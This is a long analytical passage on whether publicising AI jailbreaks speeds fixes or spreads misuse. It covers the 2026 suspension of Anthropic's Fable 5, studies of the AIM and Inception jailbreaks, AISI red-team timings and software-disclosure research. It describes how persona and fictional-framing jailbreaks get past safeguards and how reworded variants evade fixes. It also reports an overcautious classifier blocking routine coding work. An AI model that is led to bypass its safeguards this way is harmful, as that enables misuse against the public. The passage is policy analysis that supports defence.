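Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after almost 19 days offline.

By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train its new classifier. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The return also had conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

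The classifier disrupted some ordinary users' work. When it flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. In July, it-daily collected complaints from programmers, including cases in which the system switched models when asked to find unused lines of code. Developers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a file could be enough to trigger the switch.

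These false positives have lasted. On a help page that covers models up to Fable 5.2, Anthropic still tells people with routine cybersecurity tasks to expect "high fallback rates". Anthropic cut fallbacks on biology questions by about 85% in August, but those came from a separate classifier. The June fix accounts for only part of the cybersecurity problem, because Fable 5 launched with a deliberately cautious cybersecurity classifier.

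### What moved Anthropic

The press did not cause the suspension. Amazon privately told Anthropic, and then the government, about the jailbreak, which became national news only when the government acted on it. Axios was the first to report the order, after Anthropic had received it.

There wasn't enough time to see what Amazon's private report to Anthropic could achieve. Fable 5 had been on the market for barely three days when the order came, and Anthropic received the report during that time. Anthropic regards the jailbreak as minor, so by its own severity scale it would have had little reason to hurry. It might have adjusted a classifier in a few weeks, or decided that the fix wasn't worth the extra false positives.

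The order changed that calculation because it took Anthropic's best models off the market while competitors kept selling theirs, in the same month that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Kahn (2026) wrote on the first night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that the decision could discourage investors. Anthropic announced the new classifier 18 days later, and part of that time went to negotiation and government testing.

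Coverage after 12 June may have influenced how long the suspension lasted. News stories reported security experts' criticism, which put some pressure on the government to settle. They also made the affair more embarrassing for Anthropic. Neither effect is visible in the dates, since the talks stalled in the week of heaviest coverage. The published accounts do not explain why the talks resumed.

It is also uncertain whether the jailbreak was the main reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says officials never raised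 this in their talks about the jailbreak. If these concerns were decisive, something else might have triggered the same order.

The episode therefore supports one part of the case for publicity, that outside pressure can make a company fix a problem it would not otherwise have prioritized. But the pressure came from a government that could shut the product down. Bad press threatens a company's reputation, a much weaker threat that companies often survive without changing anything. Access to officials also mattered. Jassy could mention a jailbreak on a call and reach the Treasury secretary that day, while Kuszmar approached the FBI about Time Bandit without success.

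Public criticism did get Anthropic to act that same week, on a matter unrelated to jailbreaks. Fable 5 had launched with some safeguards that users could not see. By 11 June, within two days of launch and before any order, the company had apologised and promised to make them visible, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The critics were its own customers, and the remedy mostly meant telling them what the system was already doing. Jailbreaks are harder to fix, and the people who use them don't complain about them.

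### How cases enter the record

A table like the one above can mislead even if every date in it is right, because it depends on which jailbreaks get reported. Reporters favour striking jailbreaks, which companies have reason to fix quickly anyway. Many of the slowest responses are missing because reporters rarely write about a dull jailbreak that a company leaves unfixed for a year.

Researchers also tend to approach the press after a private report has failed. In a made-up example, a company receives 100 private reports in a year and fixes 70 of the jailbreaks within a month, without publicity. Of the 30 researchers still waiting, 15 find a reporter, and the company fixes 10 of those 15 jailbreaks within a week of the story. Someone who studies only the 15 stories will find that private reports failed every time and publicity worked in two cases out of three, even though 70% of all the private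 reports worked.

The right comparison is with the other 15 unresolved reports, which no reporter covered and outsiders almost never see. If the company fixed eight of those in a typical week anyway, the stories led to about two extra fixes, but if it fixed none, they led to ten.

Companies can also choose when to release a fix. A reporter usually asks for comment before publishing, which gives the company a few days' warning. The company may then rush out a fix it had planned for the following month, or hold back one that is ready to announce it in reply to the story. Press coverage gets the fix to users a month sooner in the first case and delays it by several days in the second, but the record would show a fix on the day of publication in both.

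The largest gap in the evidence is fixes that nobody announces. Mozilla's *The 0Din Discovery That Strengthened Amazon’s AI Shopping* describes a flaw that bounty researchers found in Rufus, the shopping assistant on Amazon's website. The flaw is public mainly because Mozilla wanted to promote its bounty programme. OpenAI mentions more than a dozen reports from the UK's AI Security Institute, which likewise shows that private reporting can lead to fixes, but not how many fixes or how quickly.

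Bounty programmes could supply better data, since they record when each report arrived and when the company closed it. Researchers could then use the news cycle to help separate the effect of attention from that of severity. A story about a jailbreak gets less attention during an election or a war than in a quiet week, for reasons unrelated to the jailbreak's severity. If companies fixed similar jailbreaks sooner after stories in quiet weeks, attention would be the likely cause. Researchers would need several hundred dated cases, excluding any that a company had delayed or hurried to suit the news.

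## Whether the fixes hold

A company can block a published prompt within a day and still leave the weakness that made it work. Mindgard's researchers, for instance, said that small changes to their prompt got past OpenAI's new measures. Anyone who copied the original from a news story would then need only a slightly different version, which forum users often supply quickly.

Persona exploits show why this happens. Models are trained to follow instructions and play roles, and also to refuse harmful requests. A persona exploit brings the two into conflict, and many wordings can do that. Suppose a prompt contains 20 words that each have one good synonym. Swapping synonyms alone gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, versions, and a filter that searches for the published text blocks only one of them.

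To block the rest, the company has to train a classifier, or the model itself, on what the versions have in common. That can block wordings nobody has tried yet, but also harmless requests. A novelist who asks a chatbot to speak as an amoral villain may write something very similar to a persona exploit.

### The same prompt on two dates

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, measured how well one popular jailbreak worked as OpenAI updated its models. They compiled 100 questions that a model should not answer directly. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each question plainly, then with AIM, the persona exploit with the most votes on JailbreakChat. They labelled the replies by hand and counted the direct answers.

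| Model | Plain question, March | Plain question, June | With AIM, March | With AIM, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

AIM became much less effective on GPT-4, but in June it still got the model to answer 31 questions, compared with five without the jailbreak. It worked almost as well as before on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. A company may therefore be right that it has fixed a jailbreak on its best model while most of its users can still use the jailbreak on another model.

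OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed, so it may not have been targeting AIM. GPT-4 became less willing to answer questions in general over those months. The share of opinion survey questions it would answer fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. It also got worse at following simple formatting instructions. A persona exploit is largely a set of instructions, so a model that follows fewer instructions might resist AIM better even if nobody had worked on jailbreaks.

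The study by Shen and colleagues also found prompts that lasted. Five of their jailbreaks succeeded in about 95% of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. However, they counted the days a prompt was available and did not test it on each of those days. Both studies are also dated, because they tested models that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

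Some published jailbreaks go unfixed because the companies don't act on them. Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) report in *Dark LLMs* that many of the leading models they tried were still vulnerable to a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. They then broadened it into a universal jailbreak that got past the safeguards of nearly every model they tested.

The researchers, from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, reported this to several companies directly and through bug bounty programmes. Some companies never replied, and others said jailbreaks were outside the scope of their programmes. The paper names no vulnerable models and gives no success rates, so it is unclear how well the original method still worked, or whether any company had tried to block it. The case is still a counterexample to the idea that publication is enough to get a jailbreak fixed. However, it is weak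 evidence about the press, because a Reddit post attracts less attention than a newspaper story.

### From one example to a whole class

A company can use a language model to generate variants of a jailbreak instead of waiting for users to send every one. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a model summarised the strategy behind a single example and then wrote new prompts that applied it to other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts per strategy and trained a classifier on the results and on harmless questions from WildChat. They then adjusted the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a request, to keep it from refusing more harmless questions than before.

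Most of the improvement came from the generated prompts. When the researchers trained the classifier only on many repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the known strategies and unseen variants. With the generated prompts, that fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the prompts also helped, but less, with the attack success rate falling by about 40% from the weakest model to the strongest.

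The drop from 12% to 1.3% matters more for casual users than for determined ones. If every attempt has an independent 12% chance of success, an attacker has a 54% chance of succeeding within six tries (1 − 0.88^6). At 1.3%, it takes about 53 tries to reach a 50% chance (1 − 0.987^53). Most curious readers would give up long before that, but someone with software that sends prompts automatically would keep going unless the company noticed and banned the account.

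The team also tried a simpler defence, in which a language model writes text patterns that match the known jailbreaks. After seeing one example of each strategy, the model wrote patterns that cut the success rate of similar prompts more than 15-fold but did considerably worse on variants. A company that tested such a filter only on the prompts it had received could honestly report a fix that a slightly reworded prompt would get past. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the new Fable 5 classifier also concerns the technique Amazon reported, so it may not apply to variants.

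Peng and colleagues assumed that a company can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it. Their approach therefore works best when an attacker needs many answers to do serious harm, because the company has time to respond. It is much less suitable when one answer is enough. They also warned that attackers who know how the defence adapts might design jailbreaks to exploit it. They tested GPT-4o and two small open-weight models in 2024, so their percentages are also dated, though the method does not depend on those models.

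### Retraining every week

Even a good classifier goes out of date, as Piet and colleagues found with the detector they left unchanged for nine months. To keep it current, they retrained it every week on new requests that it had itself labelled as jailbreaks or harmless, treating those labels as correct. People labelled only the first month of data. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. This worked as well as retraining on data labelled entirely by people.

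Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because universal jailbreaks changed gradually in 2023. A detector that recognises one version of DAN will probably recognise the next, lightly edited version, and training on that one prepares it for the version after. The method fails when a completely new kind of jailbreak appears, because the detector labels it harmless and the retraining then reinforces the mistake.

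The researchers built a second system for such cases. It separates a suspected exploit from its payload, combines the exploit with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. With both systems set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the second system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the weekly detector missed 0.2%. But the second system found some new types that the weekly detector had not caught. At that setting, a service with a million harmless requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms, so the researchers suggest using the second system to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

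These results also come from 2023 data and cover only jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and sent in a single message. The researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, but attackers who follow news of a fix might well try to do so.

Press coverage could make a jailbreak easier to detect automatically. If thousands of readers paste in the same prompt, the company's logs quickly fill with examples, which help the defence but exist only because those readers used the jailbreak. A jailbreak that 20 people keep to themselves produces far fewer examples, so the Anarchy users' secrecy may have protected their prompts from automatic detection as well as from human attention.

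### The Inception case

The CERT Coordination Center's April 2025 advisory covered two jailbreaks. David Kuszmar, who had also found Time Bandit, found one of them and called it Inception. It hides a forbidden request inside a fictional scenario, and almost identical wording worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

The advisory's claim that various companies had altered their services is hard to confirm from the responses it lists. Only DeepSeek sent a statement, which described the problem as "a traditional jailbreak attack" and promised to keep improving its protections. The center marks DeepSeek as not affected by Inception, although the same advisory lists it among the affected services. The other six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have the status "Unknown". They may have made changes without announcing them, but nobody can date or test a fix from this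 record.

*How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), published in IEEE Spectrum in July 2026, described weaknesses that worked on nearly all major models and called for companies to slow down deployment. The complaint that iGuRu.gr relayed in December concerns Inception prompts that still worked on Claude after Anthropic had marked them "resolved". Kuszmar tried them again about 20 months after the center notified Anthropic, and he thinks even the most basic blacklist would have caught them.

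Identical text is the easiest thing to block. Anthropic might have closed the report without changing anything, or it might have blocked the prompts on its 2025 models and the weakness returned in a later one. It might also have decided that the answers were too harmless to matter. The advisory rates each jailbreak as low in severity on its own, although Kuszmar says the seven jailbreaks he worked on produced instructions for making drugs and advice on enriching uranium. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know which Claude model he tested, what he asked it and how often the prompts worked. Anthropic is not known to have replied.

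If Kuszmar is right, a private report, an official advisory and press coverage together did not produce a lasting fix. The 2025 coverage described Inception without printing the prompts, so few outsiders could have checked whether Claude still answered them.

### How long experts need now

The most useful figures on current safeguards come from AISI, whose experts time how long they take to break a system. The table combines AISI's results with figures from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by its red team leader, and from reports on two OpenAI models released in 2026.

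| System | Type of request | Time experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, using a public jailbreak |
| Another leading system, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours, using a new jailbreak |
| Model in *State of Jailbreaks* | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Malicious hacking | 6 hours |
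| GPT-5.6 before launch, 2026 | Malicious hacking | Within hours for some jailbreaks |

AISI attributes the progress on biological misuse to extra layers of safeguards and to companies working harder to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. This is some of the best evidence that fixes can add up to a stronger defence. The 2026 figures in the table concern hacking, so comparing them with the biological misuse figures doesn't show that progress has stopped.

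The protection is also uneven. The five-hour and ten-minute figures in *State of Jailbreaks* come from the same model, and the speaker attributed the difference to how much companies had invested in guarding against particular kinds of misuse. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). An old jailbreak found in a news archive may therefore fail on one chatbot and work on another.

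The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied for the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. So even an expert tester with a working jailbreak and a cooperative company may be unable to confirm a fix.

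OpenAI put more effort into finding jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6 in July. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, adds a countermeasure and retests. The company says the new safeguards against hacking on its largest model, Sol, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones. It admits that they may also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

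The security vendor Penligent, citing the same document, reports that AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted hacking jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but only on OpenAI's own tests.

Expert hours are becoming a less reliable measure of how hard a system is to break as attackers automate their work. In February 2026 AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team sending thousands of automated prompts to one model until its safeguards failed. Such automation could reduce the time an expert spends on an attack even if the safeguards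 were no weaker. The number of attempts, and how many of them set off a warning, would then be a better measure.

### What a published example gives a defender

Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a company can learn a lot from its first example of a new jailbreak strategy. If the company already has the prompt from its logs or a private report, publishing it in a newspaper adds almost nothing to the training data. A private report with the full text is as useful for training as a newspaper story that prints it, and it doesn't give the jailbreak to copycats.

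Private testers can also learn things that a published prompt doesn't show. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and internal guidance on biological misuse. AISI's testers could see the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and could have individual protections switched off to examine the others separately. This access helps engineers find out which part of the system failed, while a researcher without it can only report that a prompt worked.

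When several companies share a weakness, a published prompt reaches all of them, along with firms that make separate filters for open-weight models, while a private report to one company leaves the others exposed. Inception worked on eight services, and Mindgard's image jailbreak worked on both ChatGPT and Grok. An intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center can notify the main companies privately, but it may miss smaller developers.

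Outsiders can also use a published prompt to check a fix. Chen and colleagues could compare two versions of GPT-4 because the text of AIM was on a public website. When a jailbreak is reported privately, usually only the company and the person who reported it can repeat the test. But that person can share the prompt with an independent tester, who can try it and its variants on each new model without making it public.

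A news story can therefore leave out the prompt without weakening the fix, provided the company gets the full text some other way. Sending the text is not always enough, as Fire and colleagues found, because the company may ignore the report.

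## What software vulnerabilities show about the trade-off

Since the early 2000s, researchers have measured how soon software vendors patch a flaw once it is public, and how many attacks follow. Nobody has published comparable figures for jailbreaks. The software studies give a rough idea of how much publicity can speed up fixes and increase attacks, and simple arithmetic shows when one effect outweighs the other.

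### How much sooner vendors release a patch

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) provides the main evidence that disclosure speeds up patches. It combines records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran the Bugtraq mailing list. It estimates that disclosure raises a vendor's chance of releasing a patch on any given day, if it has not already done so, by nearly two and a half times.

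Suppose that a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching a flaw nobody has disclosed. It will take 100 days on average. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the average falls to 40 days. (The 1% is invented.)

The team also found that vendors patched flaws disclosed by CERT faster than flaws disclosed elsewhere. CERT may have picked more serious flaws, but vendors may also have taken a warning from CERT more seriously than a post on a mailing list. If so, who publishes a flaw can matter as much as how many people read about it. That would fit the Time Bandit case, in which OpenAI responded to the CERT Coordination Center after Kuszmar and a news site got no answer.

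Raw patch times can be misleading unless the comparison allows for how severe the flaws are. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plots the team's figures for 2001 to 2003 as survival curves, which show the share of flaws still unpatched after a given number of days. But researchers may report the worst flaws privately and publish the milder ones, and vendors tend to fix the worst first. The published flaws could then take longer to fix even if publicity sped up patching.

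### How many attacks follow

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied the attackers through traffic records from 14 honeypots. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate users, which makes attacks easy to recognise. The records cover nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers searched them for attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws, some still secret, some public but unpatched, and some patched.

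The study first compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change in attacks on flaws that were still secret, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks a day per computer. A regression that compared each flaw with itself over time gave a much smaller increase of 0.11 attacks a day.

The larger figure appears to rest on an arithmetic mistake. Average daily attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, but the paper's table lists this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the average effect of publication from 0.74 to about 0.25, which is hard to distinguish from zero with a standard error of around 0.33. The paper also uses this entry to estimate that patching a published flaw prevents 0.48 attacks a day, and the correction brings that estimate close to zero.

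The evidence on patches is mixed. In the regression, attacks rose slightly after a patch, but they fell sharply in a model that allowed for the time since publication and since the patch. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few heavily attacked flaws could easily sway the averages. The study supports the view that publication brings more attacks, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of how many more.

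It also suggests that a patch can help attackers. When a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came 40 days later on average, compared with 16 days when the patch came out at the same time. The researchers think attackers learn from the patch how the flaw works and can then attack people who have not installed it.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, found much larger increases. Using data from 11 million Windows computers running security software from Symantec, where Bilge worked, they found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them (zero-day vulnerabilities). The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case for 30 months.

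Fifteen of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers before disclosure. Afterwards, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw. Of the flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure, 42% came under attack within 30 days.

Attackers had exploited all 18 flaws before disclosure, but most attacks came afterwards. Similarly, if a newspaper printed a jailbreak that a few people were sharing on Discord, most of its use could come after publication.

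However, the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the later attacks were caused by disclosure. Some of these flaws would have spread among criminals anyway. The study also measured attacks differently in the two periods, counting downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. That could explain part of the increase, but hardly a factor of 100,000.

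Bilge and Dumitras do not claim that their result settles the debate against full disclosure. They point out that its supporters expect more attacks and count on them to push vendors to patch faster. The two sides disagree about whether faster patches are worth the extra attacks.

### Full disclosure against limited disclosure

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, came closest to measuring both effects together. They compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws reported first to the vendor or to security companies, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's seminar notes on the paper.

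After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and a firm not yet attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. But the attacks ended sooner, and their total number was about the same as under limited disclosure. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that full disclosure led firms to put countermeasures in place earlier, so attackers gave up on the flaw and moved to others. They do not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

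Even if the total number of attacks is the same, the harm can be distributed differently. A thousand attacks on 200 firms may do more damage than a thousand on 100 firms if the first successful attack on each firm does most of the harm. Weaker and less sophisticated organisations may also suffer more from disclosure, according to the summary.

Full disclosure also had a larger effect when many other flaws were coming out, perhaps because security staff were already busy. By the same logic, a jailbreak story might do more harm in a week when the company is also launching a model.

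### What news coverage adds to disclosure

None of these four studies separates the effect of news coverage from that of disclosure itself. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, for example, count a flaw as published once it appears in a public forum such as CERT or Bugtraq, or on the vendor's website. Attackers and security staff read those sources whether or not a newspaper covers the flaw. To isolate the effect of press coverage, a researcher would have to compare flaws that were equally public and equally severe but differed in whether they made the news.

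Help Net Security's *How mainstream media coverage affects vulnerability management* argues that news stories make more people aware that they should update their software, but that executives, boards and regulators may then demand an immediate response to a flaw that isn't critical to the company, while security staff have more important work. An AI company could likewise move engineers from a dangerous but obscure jailbreak to a famous, trivial one. A study that measured only the time taken to fix the famous jailbreak would count this as a benefit of press coverage.

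The evidence on how much detail matters is better. The software equivalent of a printed prompt is exploit code, a working program that attacks the flaw. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction V7*, an industry report, found that about a third of the flaws attackers had exploited had public exploit code. That third accounted for nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, across six times as many organisations. People probably write code for the flaws that are most useful to attack, so the code did not cause the whole difference. But the gap is large enough to suggest that an easy-to-copy method matters more than the news that a flaw exists.

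### A break-even calculation

For a jailbreak, a simple formula can express Schneier's window of exposure as a number of successful uses:

successful misuse = aT + ra(L − T)

Here *a* is the number of attempts per day, *T* is the number of days until the fix, *r* is the share of attempts that still succeed after the fix, and *L* is the length of the whole period in days. The first part counts misuse before the fix, assuming every attempt succeeds. The second part counts attempts that get past the fix.

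Take a period of 90 days and a fix that lets through 20% of attempts. All the numbers in this example are invented. Without coverage, people make 100 attempts a day and the company takes 60 days to fix the jailbreak:

100 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 × 30 = 6,600

With coverage, attempts rise to 500 a day, but the company has a fix in 7 days:

500 × 7 + 0.2 × 500 × 83 = 11,800

The company acts 53 days sooner and misuse still nearly doubles, mostly because so many people keep trying after the fix. But readers may lose interest. If attempts fall back to 100 a day once the fix arrives, the total is lower than it would have been without the story:

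500 × 7 + 0.2 × 100 × 83 = 5,160

Between these two cases, each extra day of heavy use after the fix adds 80 successes (0.2 × 400). The total number of successes is the same with or without coverage if heavy use lasts 18 days beyond the fix, or 25 days in all.

The result depends just as much on the quality of the fix. The table shows the same calculation with a better fix and a worse one.

| Attempts that succeed after the fix | No coverage | Coverage, attention fades at the fix | Coverage, attention lasts 90 days |
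|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,150 | 3,915 | 5,575 |
| 20% | 6,600 | 5,160 | 11,800 |
| 50% | 7,500 | 7,650 | 24,250 |

Coverage reduces misuse if the fix stops 95% of attempts, even if attention never fades. But if the fix stops only half of attempts, coverage slightly increases misuse, even if readers lose interest on the day of the fix.

Real attention probably falls somewhere between the last two columns. Roberto Santos, a Malwarebytes researcher quoted in TechTarget, says that everyone talks about a vulnerability in the first days of its exploitation and fewer people do later. But attackers can keep using a software flaw for years. Jailbreaks can also become popular again, as DAN did on TikTok more than a year after its first wave of publicity.

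The calculation also depends on how long the company would have taken to produce a fix without the story, which is 60 days in the example. If a private report would have produced the same fix in 14 days, misuse without coverage would have been only 2,920 successes, and the story would have added 2,240 even with attention fading at the fix. On those assumptions, coverage helps only when the company would otherwise have needed more than 42 days. So it matters a great deal whether OpenAI was already working on Mindgard's report when the BBC called.

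With a complete fix (r = 0), coverage reduces misuse if it shortens the time to a fix by a larger factor than it raises the number of attempts. If the estimate by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang applied to jailbreaks, coverage would shorten the average time to a fix by a factor of about 2.5, so it would do net harm if it raised attempts by a larger factor than that. Mitra and Ransbotham's equal totals suggest that the two factors were roughly equal for software flaws in 2006 and 2007.

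Economists have built fuller versions of this calculation. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long a vendor may keep a flaw private while it works on a patch. The deadline affects the quality of the patch as well as its speed, which the formula above leaves out. The paper finds that neither permanent secrecy nor immediate disclosure is best, and that the public body can push the vendor to act sooner by shortening the deadline.

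### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

**When a company hosts its own AI model, users do not have to install the fix.** The company therefore avoids the delay seen with software patches, which some organisations take years to install. Kenna Security reports that organisations took about 22 days to reach a given stage in fixing flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days to reach the same stage for Linux and SAP software.

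As a result, *r* in the formula starts high for software and falls as people install the patch, while for a hosted chatbot it may start low and rise as people find new wordings. A news story about a patched software flaw can still help by prompting readers to update. A story about a jailbreak that the company has already fixed offers readers no such protection, and may lead some to look for a variant.

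People at risk from jailbreaks can also do less to protect themselves than firms with vulnerable software. Mitra and Ransbotham attribute the early end of attacks to firms protecting themselves once they knew about the flaw. If someone uses a jailbroken chatbot to write a scam email, the recipient cannot install anything to repair the chatbot. Coverage of jailbreaks therefore lacks one of the benefits that may have offset the extra attacks in their study, and it can help almost entirely by prompting the company to act.

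Hosting also makes fixes harder for attackers to study. Attackers can examine a software patch to find the flaw, which may be why attacks came sooner when a patch accompanied the announcement. With a new classifier on a company's servers, they can only send prompts and see which ones it blocks.

**Many jailbreaks have no complete fix.** Programmers can often remove a software flaw by correcting the faulty code, but fixing a jailbreak usually leaves some variants working. If publicity leads to a hasty fix, the table's bottom row may be more realistic than its top row.

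**One technique can affect many companies.** When software products share a flaw because they share code, one corrected version can often fix them all, but each AI company has to build and test its own defence against a shared jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak works on two chatbots, each with the usage in the example above. Without coverage, the combined total is 13,200. If a story raises attempts on both for a week and both companies fix the problem in 7 days, the total falls to 10,320. If only the company named in the story fixes it in 7 days and the other still takes 60, the total rises to 14,560.

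Some successful jailbreaks do much more harm than others. An attack on somebody's computer is hostile almost by definition, but a person who tries a jailbreak may only want a rude poem. Total misuse can therefore rise while serious misuse falls, or the reverse.

Suppose that two of the 100 daily attempts in the example come from people with serious criminal plans, and that the news story attracts only curious readers, so serious attempts stay at two a day. Over the 90 days, these attempts succeed 132 times without coverage, compared with about 47 times with coverage and a fix in 7 days. Serious misuse falls by almost two thirds, even though total misuse may have risen to 11,800.

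That assumes the fix works as well against criminals as against casual users. Criminals are likely to try more variants, and if 80% of their attempts still succeed after the fix, coverage lowers their total only from 168 to about 147. Criminals who already follow the forums have less to learn from the story, but it could also attract new ones, and a few new users with dangerous aims could matter more than thousands of harmless ones.

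The software data are also old. They cover flaws and attacks from the early 2000s to 2011, and companies have since changed how they distribute updates. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects that AI may soon bring back a time when widespread vulnerabilities caused most incidents, as they did when the SQL Slammer worm disrupted the internet in January 2003. If he is right, the older data may become more relevant again.

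### Why disclosure delays are shrinking

Coordinated disclosure relies on nobody else finding the flaw while the vendor works on it. Jeff Kaufman (2026) argues in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* that AI is making this less likely. Researchers often give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, and in the past it was very likely that no one else would notice it in that time. Now many groups use AI to search the same software for flaws.

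His example is a flaw in Linux from the spring of 2026. Hyunwoo Kim reported it to a closed list of security engineers, and Kuan-Ting Chen reported it independently nine hours later. Kim had also posted the patch in public without saying that it fixed a serious flaw. Linux developers commonly do this, hoping that the fix will go unnoticed among many other changes. Someone recognised what the patch was for and said so publicly, which ended the embargo, the agreed period of silence.

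AI makes such patches easier to spot. Kaufman gave one, with its description, to three leading models, and all three identified it as a security fix. When he removed the description, one model labelled it a definite security fix, one a probable fix and one an unlikely one. He ran each test once and had no control group, so he offers the results only as an illustration. He favours very short embargoes, expects them to get shorter still, and notes that AI can also help defenders finish their work in time.

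Some open-source maintainers have reached a similar view. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a 2026 Openwall mailing list discussion, Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Alan Coopersmith replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several widely used internet address servers seemed to agree.

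The argument applies partly to jailbreaks. If several people are likely to find the same jailbreak within days, a reporter who waits three months keeps it from fewer people than the delay suggests. AISI's automated search for universal jailbreaks makes such rediscovery more plausible. But a second researcher who finds a jailbreak may add only one person to those who know it, whereas a national news story could spread it to thousands who would never have searched for it.

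## What reporters and researchers should publish, and when

Anyone who finds a jailbreak, or gets one from a source, has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait and how much to publish. Software researchers have had rules for this for decades, but some rest on assumptions about flaws and patches that don't hold for jailbreaks.

### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Coordinated disclosure begins with a private report detailed enough for the company to reproduce the flaw. The two sides then agree on a publication date while the company works on a fix. If the company stops replying, some finders warn it and then publish, while others ask an intermediary for help. According to *An Overview of the Coordination Process* by CERT/CC, one such intermediary, CERT/CC checks the report, decides whether to take the case and tries to reach the company. It begins planning for publication 45 days after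 its first attempt at contact.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day deadline for publishing a flaw, even if there is no fix. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to an industry standard. It thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. It also rejects waiting indefinitely, because researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to go public to force a fix. It published its advisory on the Time Bandit jailbreak 45 days after OpenAI was notified.

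Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix them. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| Extra time | Negotiable | 14 days if a fix is about to arrive |
| If attackers already use the flaw | Probably shorter | 7 days |
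| Who hears before publication | Trusted parties who can help with a solution | By default, only whoever has to fix it |

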